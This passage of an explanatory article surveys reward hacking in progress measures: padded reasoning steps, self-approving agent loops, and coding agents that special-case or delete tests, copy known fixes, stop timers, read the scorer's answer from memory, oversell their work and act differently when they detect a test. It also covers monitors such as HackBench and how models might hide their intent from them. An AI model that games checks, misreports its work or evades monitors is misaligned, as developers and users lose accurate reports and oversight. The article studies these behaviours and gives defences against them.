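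ProgAgent uses its progress estimate as a potential, which prevents the robot from earning reward by cycling through the same states. But because ProgAgent has no separate task reward, the robot keeps the reward from a final estimate that is wrongly high, for example if opening the wrong drawer looks like success.

### Checking what the robot achieved

Luo and colleagues tried multiplying Robometer's score by the output of a small success classifier, trained on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Most of these attempts came from policies that earlier training had changed, including some trained against learned rewards, so the classifier's training data contained the kinds of failure that optimization produces.

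In a second set of drawer experiments, with a different initial policy, training on Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Training on Robometer and the classifier together raised success by 15.5 points and lowered wrong-drawer failures by 0.6. The classifier alone did about as well, raising success by 15.8 points and lowering wrong-drawer failures by 1.2, so adding Robometer's score to the classifier's had no measurable benefit.

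Another repair needs a simulator but no labels. After each attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, so the attempt looks like a failure. The average score for such failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts.

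Policies trained on the corrected images did about as well in simulation as those trained on the drawer's true position. On the real robot, they succeeded about as often as policies trained on the original images, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent. Penalising any movement of the other drawers didn't work, because successful attempts often nudged them too.

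## Scoring the intermediate steps of language models

A language model writes out its steps when it solves a mathematics problem, so a scorer doesn't have to infer progress from camera images. For training problems, a program can check the final answer. Scoring the intermediate steps is harder. Tev compares half-finished work with a hidden correct version, but a mathematics problem may have many valid solutions, and a line from one may not match any line of another. Designers therefore often train a second model to score the steps.

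A process reward model reads the problem and the solution so far, then scores the latest step, often between 0 and 1. To train it, designers need many examples of right and wrong steps. People can label them, but that is expensive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) produced the labels automatically in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. After each step, a language model tried to finish the solution eight times, and a program labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

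Such labels show only that a step does no harm, not that it helps. If a solution is going well, adding the line "Step done" won't prevent the model from finishing it, so the line counts as correct.

### How empty steps add up

The simplest way to use the scores in training is to add them up and combine the sum with a reward for the right answer. Suppose a solution has five sound steps that score 0.8 each, for a sum of 4.0. If the model adds ten empty steps that score 0.9 each, the sum rises to 13.0.

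The reward for a right answer may not offset this. Gao and colleagues set it at 5 points, so the padded solution would earn 13.0 with a wrong answer, more than the 9.0 that the five sound steps would earn with a right one.

In experiments from 2024, they used such sums to train models that are small by current standards. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, one model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 without containing any mathematics. Later steps such as "Step nothing" scored only 0.13, but even that added to the total, which reached 146.42. As the solutions grew longer, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

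The table gives the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Clip and Delta are two remedies that Gao and colleagues proposed.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% |
| Right answer plus summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answer plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answer plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
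| Right answer plus step scores with both | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell further after that.

### Limiting what the steps can earn

Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0).

No step can earn more than zero, so extra steps can't raise the total. Delta instead gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except for the last two. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a right answer. When the step rewards are added together, the later scores cancel, leaving the score of the first step.

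*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposed a third remedy, PURE, which values a solution by its worst step. The idea comes from a common way of choosing between finished solutions, which is to rank them by their lowest step score. The next table applies the rules to the example, leaving out the reward for a right answer.

| Rule | Five sound steps | Five sound, ten empty | One empty step |
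|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 13.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| Clip, η = 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clip, η = 0.95 | −0.75 | −1.25 | −0.05 |
| Delta | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Worst step (PURE) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Averaging the step scores still favours padding when empty steps score higher than sound ones. Gao and colleagues found that both averaging and a fixed penalty per step could favour repetition over a correct solution.

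With a Clip threshold of 0.8, padding neither gains nor loses points. At 0.95, it loses half a point, but sound steps lose points too, so the model has an incentive to write as few steps as possible.

Delta stops padding from raising the total reward but doesn't correct the scores themselves. Training credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that point on, which under Delta equals the step's own score plus any reward for a right answer. An empty step scored 0.9 still gets more credit than a sound one scored 0.8. Clipping the scores at 0.8 first would remove this difference, which is one reason to combine the two methods.

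Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the step scores contributed little. Gao and colleagues trained six models with both remedies and compared them with models rewarded only for right answers. Accuracy on MATH was less than one percentage point higher in five cases and slightly lower in the sixth.

### Training on the worst step

Under PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets credit equal to the lowest score, and later steps get none. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use an average that weights low scores much more heavily. With their settings, the padded solution in the example would score 0.84 instead of 0.80, so padding still helps a little. But the total can't exceed 0.9, however many steps the model adds at 0.9.

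Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. The model had learned to write about how to approach a problem without solving it, because general remarks about the approach scored well and attempts at a solution risked low scores for errors.

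Training with PURE stayed stable for more than 200 updates without using any correct answers. Cheng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 49.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for training on right answers alone. But the five scores they list for PURE also average 48.3, so the two methods appear to have tied. PURE had a clearer advantage in speed, needing about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

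Around update 270, however, the model began to give empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". This happened because a single harmless step has no bad step to lower its score, so it earns 0.9 (last column of the table), more than the five sound steps. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for "Thank you" cannot reflect that nothing follows.

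Adding correct answers for 800 of the problems, about a tenth, kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3 percent. Most of that increase came from one contest, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. Changes on the other four tests ranged from −1.1 to +3.3 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a few checked answers prevent this exploit than that they improve general mathematical ability.

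Training can still collapse when final answers are checked. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed at update 365. A few updates earlier, the model had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the answer checker accepted them. The repetition spread within five updates. Withholding rewards from solutions that a program recognised as repetitive didn't help much, because the model produced forms of repetition that the program missed.

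*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists another problem, which is that models can reach correct answers through incorrect steps. Some later methods make the reward for reasoning depend on a result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a code-writing method called Posterior-GRPO, in which the process reward depends on what happens when the code runs. This resembles the gating in Tev, and it also relies on the check being reliable.

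### Progress as a change in the chance of success

A step can be correct and still bring the solution no closer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore score a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance before it.

If the estimates are accurate, an empty step leaves the chance of success unchanged and earns zero, so ten of them add nothing to the total reward in the example.

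Suppose the chance of success starts at 30 percent. The first step of a solution raises it to 60, the second lowers it to 50, and the third contains a mistake that leads to a wrong answer and lowers it to zero. The steps earn +0.3, −0.1 and −0.5. Rewarding each step by the change in the chance of success can reinforce the good first step, whereas a reward based only on the final answer would not distinguish it from the other two.

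The three rewards add up to −0.3, the final result minus the initial chance of success, because the intermediate values cancel out. If training credited each step with the sum of all later changes, the model would learn little more than it does from the final answer alone. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step with its own change, in addition to the usual credit for the final answer.

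The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover. The model in training is a poor prover because standard training already estimates how much each step improves its own chance of success, so an extra reward for that improvement would only repeat the same information.

A very strong prover doesn't work either, since it can succeed from almost any starting point, so a good step barely changes its chances. The same is true of a very weak prover, which almost always fails. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows how different provers would score a step that raises the model's own chance of success from 10 to 30 percent.

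| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, one attempt | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| The model, best of 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| The model, best of 32 | 97% | 100% | 3 points |

The step makes a clear difference with four attempts but almost none with 32. Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the scores to choose between partial solutions. The best-of-4 prover did better than the best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers.

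Rewarding the change in a strong prover's chance of success, rather than its level, also matters. Models rewarded for the level learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could solve the problem from any rephrasing, so each one earned a high score.

To train models on progress, Setlur and colleagues had a separate model estimate the prover's chances of success. With this reward, models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were over 7 percent more accurate than with a trained scorer of final answers, and the smaller one reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, so a prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train. The separate model can still make mistakes, and these experiments don't show how well it would work under the much longer optimization that exposed PURE's flaw.

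### A score recovered from earlier training

Estimating the chance of success requires many completed attempts from each step. This is slow for an agent that uses tools, and may be impossible after an action such as sending an email. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a score from two versions of a model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after.

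Their method reverses the formula that Luo and colleagues used to explain the wrong-drawer failures, in which training multiplies the probability of a good attempt by an exponential factor. If training has raised the probability of an action, the action presumably led to more reward than the alternatives. Oh and colleagues call this score the progress advantage:

β × log(probability after training / probability before training),

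where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the earlier version. If training raises an action's probability from 10 to 20 percent, the score is 0.69β. If training lowers it to 5 percent, the score is −0.69β.

The formula scores each token, the small unit of text that a language model produces at each step. Adding up the token scores could again favour long attempts, so Oh and colleagues also use averages and minimums. They prove that the formula gives the exact advantage of each action (how much better it is than the policy's average choice) if the trained model is optimal for its reward, though real models are only approximately optimal.

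They had two models attempt tasks from four benchmarks eight times each, then used the score to pick one attempt per task. This raised the success rate from 33.1 percent for an average attempt to 38.8 percent for one model, and from 54.7 to 62.1 percent for the other. A perfect selector would have reached 45.4 and 67.5 percent. On AgentDojo, a set of tool-use tasks, a single attempt without random sampling did better than the selected one for both models.

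Oh and colleagues also tested how well the score separates successful from failed attempts at airline customer service. When they compared a random successful attempt with a random failed one, the successful attempt had the higher score 72 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the model. In a retail setting, the range was 66 to 72 percent, and a general-purpose model acting as a judge did better for three of the four models. The researchers chose the best way to combine token scores separately for each application, which probably inflates the results, although using one method throughout still beat the alternatives they tested.

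The choice of earlier version can matter a lot. For their Sokoban experiment, Oh and colleagues trained the model themselves, so they knew exactly which version it had started from. Picking attempts by score using that version found a successful one for all 64 puzzles, but using a different, related version was only 4.1 points better than picking at random.

Oh and colleagues used the progress advantage to judge attempts, not as a training reward. A model trained with it as a reward could inherit flaws from the original training. If that training had reinforced an exploit, the exploit would have become more probable and would score as progress.

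### Agents that rate their own progress

Another option that takes little work is to ask the agent to estimate its own progress. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first tried this without any training on WebShop, a simulated online store. When they prompted agents for an estimate before each action, the success rate fell from 57.4 to 53.5 percent for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8 to 36.3 percent for GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent put its progress at 80 percent because it mistook an available colour for one it had already selected.

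Estimates made with hindsight were more useful. Ma and colleagues had each model review completed attempts whose outcomes it knew and rate the progress at every step. With these reviews as examples in the prompt, success rates rose to 59.6 and 47.3 percent. When random numbers and invented explanations replaced the ratings, the rates were 57.8 and 45.3 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from simply seeing the attempts.

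Their training method, RePro, builds on this result. The agent estimates its progress as it works, then learns the outcome and rates every step again. It earns a difference reward, β(p_{t+1} − p_t), where p_t is the later rating for step t and β is a weight. Smaller rewards encourage the agent to make first estimates that match its later ratings. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4, writes the reviews for an initial round of practice, after which the agent rates itself.

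On WebShop, average success was 9.0, 11.6 and 5.8 percentage points above the baseline for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The baseline used reinforcement learning and prompted models for progress estimates, but did not reward progress. Part of the gain came from the initial practice. Models that had the practice but not the later ratings scored 4.7 to 6.6 points below the full method, based on the best result from each training run.

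Ma and colleagues also tried a level reward, which gives the agent the current estimate at every step. On WebShop, this raised the two smaller models' scores by about 3 points but lowered the largest model's by 4. On household tasks in ALFWorld, it lowered the smallest model's score by 13 points.

The baseline's estimates made a poor reward because they barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. For the smallest model, they rose almost in a straight line whether the attempt later succeeded or failed, much like the elapsed-time labels in robotics. For the largest, they hardly changed. Averaged over the steps, estimates for successful and failed attempts differed by less than 2 percentage points at every model size. With RePro, the gap was between 6 and 32 points, but a larger gap is to be expected because the agent made those ratings after learning the outcome.

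Apart from discounting, RePro's rewards add up to the agent's last rating minus its first, so an agent that learned to rate its endings generously could earn more without doing better work. This risk is reduced because the agent still earns a reward for real success, and because the training update Ma and colleagues describe applies to what the agent writes during the task, not to its later ratings. But the same model produces both the writing and the ratings, so a change in one could affect the other.

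### Loops that approve their own work

Self-assessment is riskier when it also determines which work is kept. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* tests this with an agent that edits a website to attract more signups. In each of six cycles, the agent proposes a change, and an evaluator decides whether to keep it or restore the previous version.

A simulator calculates the number of signups from four features of the site, such as its page size and the number of steps needed to sign up. It uses the same simulated visitors in every cycle, so chance differences between visitors can't be mistaken for an improvement. The agent has no network connection to the simulator and can't read its results from any file.

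The experiment compares three evaluators, with three runs each. The first relies on the agent's own report. The second is a stronger model that reads the files, the changes and its own past decisions. It is instructed to demand evidence and warned that attractive additions can reduce signups. The third accepts a change only if the number of simulated signups goes up. All runs start at about 33 signups.

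| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 6 | Accepted changes with no gain | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56 percent of the changes left signups unchanged or reduced them. One run under the first evaluator began with three real improvements, which raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added a customer quotation and other standard marketing features. The next three changes each reduced signups, bringing the total down to 91, but the evaluator accepted them all.

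The third evaluator's zero follows from its rule, so it isn't a finding. The stronger model's mistakes are more informative. It accepted 40 percent of the changes that didn't help and rejected 37.5 percent of those that did. It approved a new banner and list of benefits that lost 23 signups, and it rejected two rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16. Its reasons were plausible, but it had no information about how visitors would respond.

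A second task tested whether access to that information was the problem. The website had to meet five written requirements, such as containing a form and having exactly three steps, which the stronger model could check by reading the files. On this task, the stronger model accepted no useless changes. The agent's own reports were still unreliable, and half of the changes accepted because of them did nothing.

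Judges who read an agent's narration can also be swayed by progress that it only describes, as *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found.

Most of the outside check's benefit seems to have come from rejecting bad changes, not from the extra feedback it gave the agent by reporting the number of signups. When the researchers told the agent only whether each change had passed, the final result was 110 signups, close to the 113 with full feedback. The evidence is weak because the difference is small and each condition had only three runs.

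An outside check can still measure the wrong thing. In one cycle, the agent removed the email confirmation step, and simulated signups rose by 7. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, which is a sensible objection, but the experiment counted the rejection as an error. The size of the effects also depends on the weights the researchers gave each feature in the simulator.

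A similar pattern had appeared in a real web service, where an agent worked for six weeks and judged its own cycles by whether they produced new analysis. All 57 cycles that it evaluated passed, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the lack of growth, but its account of the problem counted as new analysis. After the developers switched to an outside check on real results, the agent went from writing analysis to releasing changes, though a single case isn't enough to establish that the new check was the cause.

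## Coding agents rewarded for tests passed and speed gained

Code looks easier to score than a line of reasoning or a website's appeal, because a program can run it and check the result. Developers mostly use two measures. One is the share of tests passed, where each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. The other is speed-up, for tasks in which the agent has to make an existing program faster:

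speed-up = reference program's time / new program's time.

If the reference takes 12 seconds and the new program takes 4, the speed-up is 3.

### What the agent can reach

Both measures depend on more than the agent's code. The share of tests passed depends on the tests and the script that counts the passes. Speed-up depends on the timer, the reference program and the inputs that both programs receive. A coding agent can normally read and edit files and run programs from a command line, so it may have access to anything on the same machine.

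Suppose the reference takes 12 seconds and the agent's current program takes 8. The table shows what the agent could do next.

| What the agent does | Reference time | Measured time | Reported speed-up | Real speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 12 s | 8 s | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Makes the program faster | 12 s | 4 s | 3 | 3 |
| Does 7 seconds of the work before the timer starts | 12 s | 1 s | 12 | 1.5 |
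| Stops the timer after half a second | 12 s | 0.5 s | 24 | 1.5 |
| Returns a stored answer | 12 s | 0.01 s | 1,200 | none |
| Slows the reference to half speed | 24 s | 8 s | 3 | 1.5 |

A 1,200-fold speed-up would make most developers suspicious. Slowing the reference program, the coding version of lowering a baseline, is harder to notice because it can produce the same figure as an honest improvement. An agent could do this by changing a setting that only the reference uses, or by running a heavy job on the machine while the scorer times the reference. Checking the new program's answers wouldn't reveal the slowdown, since those answers are correct.

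Rewarding the change in speed-up instead of its level wouldn't prevent any of these exploits, because the reading itself is false.

### Passing tests without solving the task

An agent special-cases a test when it writes code for that test's input instead of solving the general problem. If a function is supposed to add up a list of prices and the only test uses 3, 4 and 5, a version that always returns 12 will pass.

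ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating on tests easy to detect. Its tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by special-casing them. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four recent models on ImpossibleBench, and each cheated on between 78 and 100 percent of the impossible tasks.

Deleting a failing test raises the pass rate without any change to the code being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent removed a failing test from one file, then declared the tests converted, listing 16 in that file. If one test in 17 fails, deleting it raises the pass rate from 94 to 100 percent. The agent's reasoning mentioned the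 deletion, so the agent hadn't lost track of what it had done.

### Stored answers and stopped clocks

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a well-known exploit of a speed measure. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scorer calculated the correct answer and compared it with the kernel's output. But o3's code searched the memory of the running Python program for the scorer's answer and returned that.

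The code also disabled synchronization, the step in which the scorer waits for the graphics chip to finish its job before stopping the timer. The main processor sends the chip a job and carries on, so without synchronization the timer can stop while the chip is still working. o3's program gave the right answer and appeared to take almost no time.

Stored answers can also come from outside the scorer. SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed in public software projects. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) lists documented exploits, including the use of project history on SWE-bench and kernels that bypassed the intended computation on KernelBench, a benchmark of graphics-chip programs. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the related SWE-bench Pro. An auditor model judged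 that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

A copied fix works, so passing the tests shows that the code is correct, but not that the model could have written it. A user who wants a bug fixed may not mind, but a developer who trains on that reward is teaching the model to search for answers to copy.

A less blatant way to cheat on a speed test is to do the work while the timer isn't running. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a pseudonymous researcher gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 to speed up part of a software library for networks. The researcher raised the target score to make it hard to reach. Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailored its optimizations to the test inputs. Preparing data in advance is ordinary engineering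 when a program will reuse the data many times, but it becomes manufactured progress when a user would have to wait for the preparation and the measured time excludes it.

### How often current agents cheat

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested 1,860 command-line tasks for loopholes by telling three leading models to pass them without solving them. The models couldn't read the scoring code, but they still found ways to cheat on 409 tasks, or 22 percent. A judge model decided which passes were hacks, and a manual check of the first 49 hackable tasks found no false positives. Because the models were told to cheat, the figure measures how exploitable the tasks are, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

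In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the newest large comparison of agents without such instructions. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1 percent each. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

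Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, down from 14.1 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Both versions faced the same scenarios, so the drop is fairly good evidence of improvement on this kind of task, although the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Roth and colleagues' results from August 2026 look much worse. They took 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and added a folder containing each task's solution and tests, as if someone had left it there by accident. A file monitor recorded every time an agent opened these files, so no judge had to interpret the agent's behaviour. When given no warning, five models opened the files in 23 to 48 percent of runs, and did so more often on harder tasks. In runs with a general warning against exploiting flaws, half of the first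 accesses came in the first quarter of the run, so agents were often not using the folder as a last resort.

The newest models in that experiment were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't contradict the low rates for the latest releases. Rogero's review, from September 2026, also predates those releases. It found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. The Cursor audit found that they generally do, except for GPT models, and ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Claude models. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found that more capable models cheat less.

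Low cheating rates on tests may also not carry over to other work. peralice took a task with a planted shortcut and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. If Fable 5.2 can often recognise a test without that line, its test results will understate how much it cheats elsewhere. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and reports this comparison for only one environment.

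### One model, five different rates

Several of these tests included Claude Opus 5. Roth and colleagues also ran it on EvilGenie, a benchmark of programming problems in which agents can easily store the test answers or edit the test files.

| Test | Claude Opus 5's cheating rate |
|---|---|
| EvilGenie | at most 2% |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | 14.1% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no warning | 30.7% |
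| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, told not to read the folder | 0% |
| ImpossibleBench | at least 78% |

These cheating rates depend on the test, so none of them is a model's true rate. An honest agent has to fail on ImpossibleBench but can often succeed on EvilGenie, so the temptation to cheat differs. The ranking of models also changes. Among the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on all three coding benchmarks, GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on Roth and colleagues' own benchmark and the least on ImpossibleBench.

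The studies also define cheating differently. Gray Swan's scenarios cover more than passing tests. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Roth and colleagues count an agent as cheating if it opens a forbidden file, whatever it does next. In one of their runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. The paper describes a note in the folder as an instruction not to explore it, but the printed text only explains what the files are for, so some of the agents that read them may not have broken any rule they knew about. But the monitor misses every exploit that doesn't involve the folder, so total cheating could be higher.

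An unclear rule can be the whole reason a model appears to cheat. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra play chess as a test of its own ability, on a computer that also had a strong chess program. The model used the program in all 20 attempts. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts.

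Even within one experiment, the cheating rate can differ between all attempts and successful ones. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 hacking exercises. They cheated in 33.0 percent of all attempts under the basic prompt, and 37.1 percent of their successes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly, so a leaderboard based on passes would have overstated their ability by more than half.

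Rates also vary widely across other recent tests. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found reward hacking rates from 0 to 13.9 percent across 13 models. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, 2026), agents took planted shortcuts in 57.1 percent of runs, but the shortcuts were patterns in the data that no stated rule forbade using. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most denied it when asked. Readers can reasonably compare two models that faced the same tasks under the same prompt and the same definition of cheating, but they can learn almost nothing about the models by comparing figures from different tests.

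### Overselling in real use

Outside benchmarks, coding agents often receive no score. The user reads the agent's summary and decides whether the work is done, so the summary becomes the progress measure. An agent can raise this measure by declaring a half-finished task complete, just as it can raise a test score by deleting a failing test.

Zhang and the Docent team at Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, looked for overselling and monitor evasion in about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Overselling meant making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work, such as hiding remaining errors. Monitor evasion meant weakening a review process without the user's permission. A language model judged each session against detailed written criteria, which the researchers had refined on sessions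 they checked themselves. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to a live product.

| Source | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The often-quoted figure of about 2 percent therefore applies only to SWE-chat. Across both sources, severe overselling occurred in about 1 percent of sessions. The large gap between the two sources suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agent and for what. Zhang warns against using the data to rank models, because they handled different sets of tasks.

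Agents now write so much code that even a 1 percent rate would mean many incidents. These figures also exclude milder overselling, which the judge flagged separately.

### One command in a million characters

Overselling appears in a summary that someone can read, but a hack during a long research task may be a single command among hundreds. Meta's *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, which tests whether a monitor can find such hacks in agents' logs. The agents had to improve some metric, for example by writing better machine-learning code. Meta defines a hack as gaining reward by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task. The commands in each log are numbered, and the monitor has to identify which ones are hacks.

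The HackBench benchmark has 169 logs, of which 41 contain hacks that agents came up with themselves and 128 contain hacks that the researchers inserted (Yang, 2026, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*). The typical log is over a million characters long. Logs average 264 commands, and typically only one of them is a hack.

Scores use F1, which combines the share of reported commands that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor reports. Suppose a log of 264 commands contains one hack. A monitor that reports only the hack scores 100, one that also reports one other command scores 67, and one that reports all 264 scores less than 1. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61.47, while every other model scored below 53. Some reported many commands that weren't hacks, and others missed most of the hacks.

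Every log in HackBench contains a hack, so it can't measure how often a monitor would flag a run without one. That rate matters if hacks are rare. Suppose 2 percent of runs contain a hack, and a monitor catches all of them but also flags 5 percent of the other runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it would flag 20 with hacks and 49 without, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

Monitors do better on short tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous hacks in programming problems. However, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 categories of exploits, so a monitor probably could not rely on a fixed set of warning signs.

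Rogero notes that subtracting points whenever a monitor detects cheating can teach models to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning while they continue to cheat, which would make later hacks harder to find.

### How cheating spreads between agents

A hack that nobody detects can become an example for other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy the faulty test, and only 7 percent of agents working alone broke this rule.

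Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. Each team had a shared file that listed the code its members had submitted in the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33 percent) cheated. The file was still empty, so they couldn't have learned to cheat from a teammate. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

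The sentence didn't permit cheating. It only described how the scorer worked, and for many agents that was enough to outweigh the rule.

Examples had an even stronger effect. Newsroom America reports that 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid planted a faulty test in every problem, so these rates don't measure how often teams cheat in ordinary work. But the results show a danger in letting agents build on one another's accepted code. When a scorer accepts one agent's hack, that agent's score rises and the other agents can copy the hack.

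### Hidden tests and clean reruns

If agents special-case the tests they can see, the obvious remedy is to score them on hidden tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure cheating. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine features, as real users would. In a text editor, for example, pasting and undoing might each work while undoing a paste fails. The measure of cheating is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

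This gap also includes honest mistakes, since a programmer who never looked at the tests could have written the same bug. It is better evidence that a pass rate overstates the quality of the code than that an agent cheated. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests caught very few hacks that a language-model judge had missed.

Hidden tests also fail to detect a copied solution, because it passes every correct test. An agent may also find out what the hidden tests are. Rogero cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Even without an exploit, an agent that learns after each attempt which hidden tests it failed can adjust its code until it passes them. Limiting the number of scored attempts, or reporting only the total number of tests passed, slows this down.

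Rerunning the agent's program on a fresh machine protects the score from tampering. The scorer copies only the program to that machine, adds the original tests and reference, and measures everything there. Deleting tests, editing the scoring script or slowing the reference on the old machine has no effect on the score.

But a clean machine wouldn't have stopped o3's kernel, because the exploit was in the submitted program, which would have searched the memory for the answer on any machine. To prevent this, the scorer has to run the submission as a separate process that can't access the scorer's memory, and calculate the correct answer somewhere else or after the submission has run.

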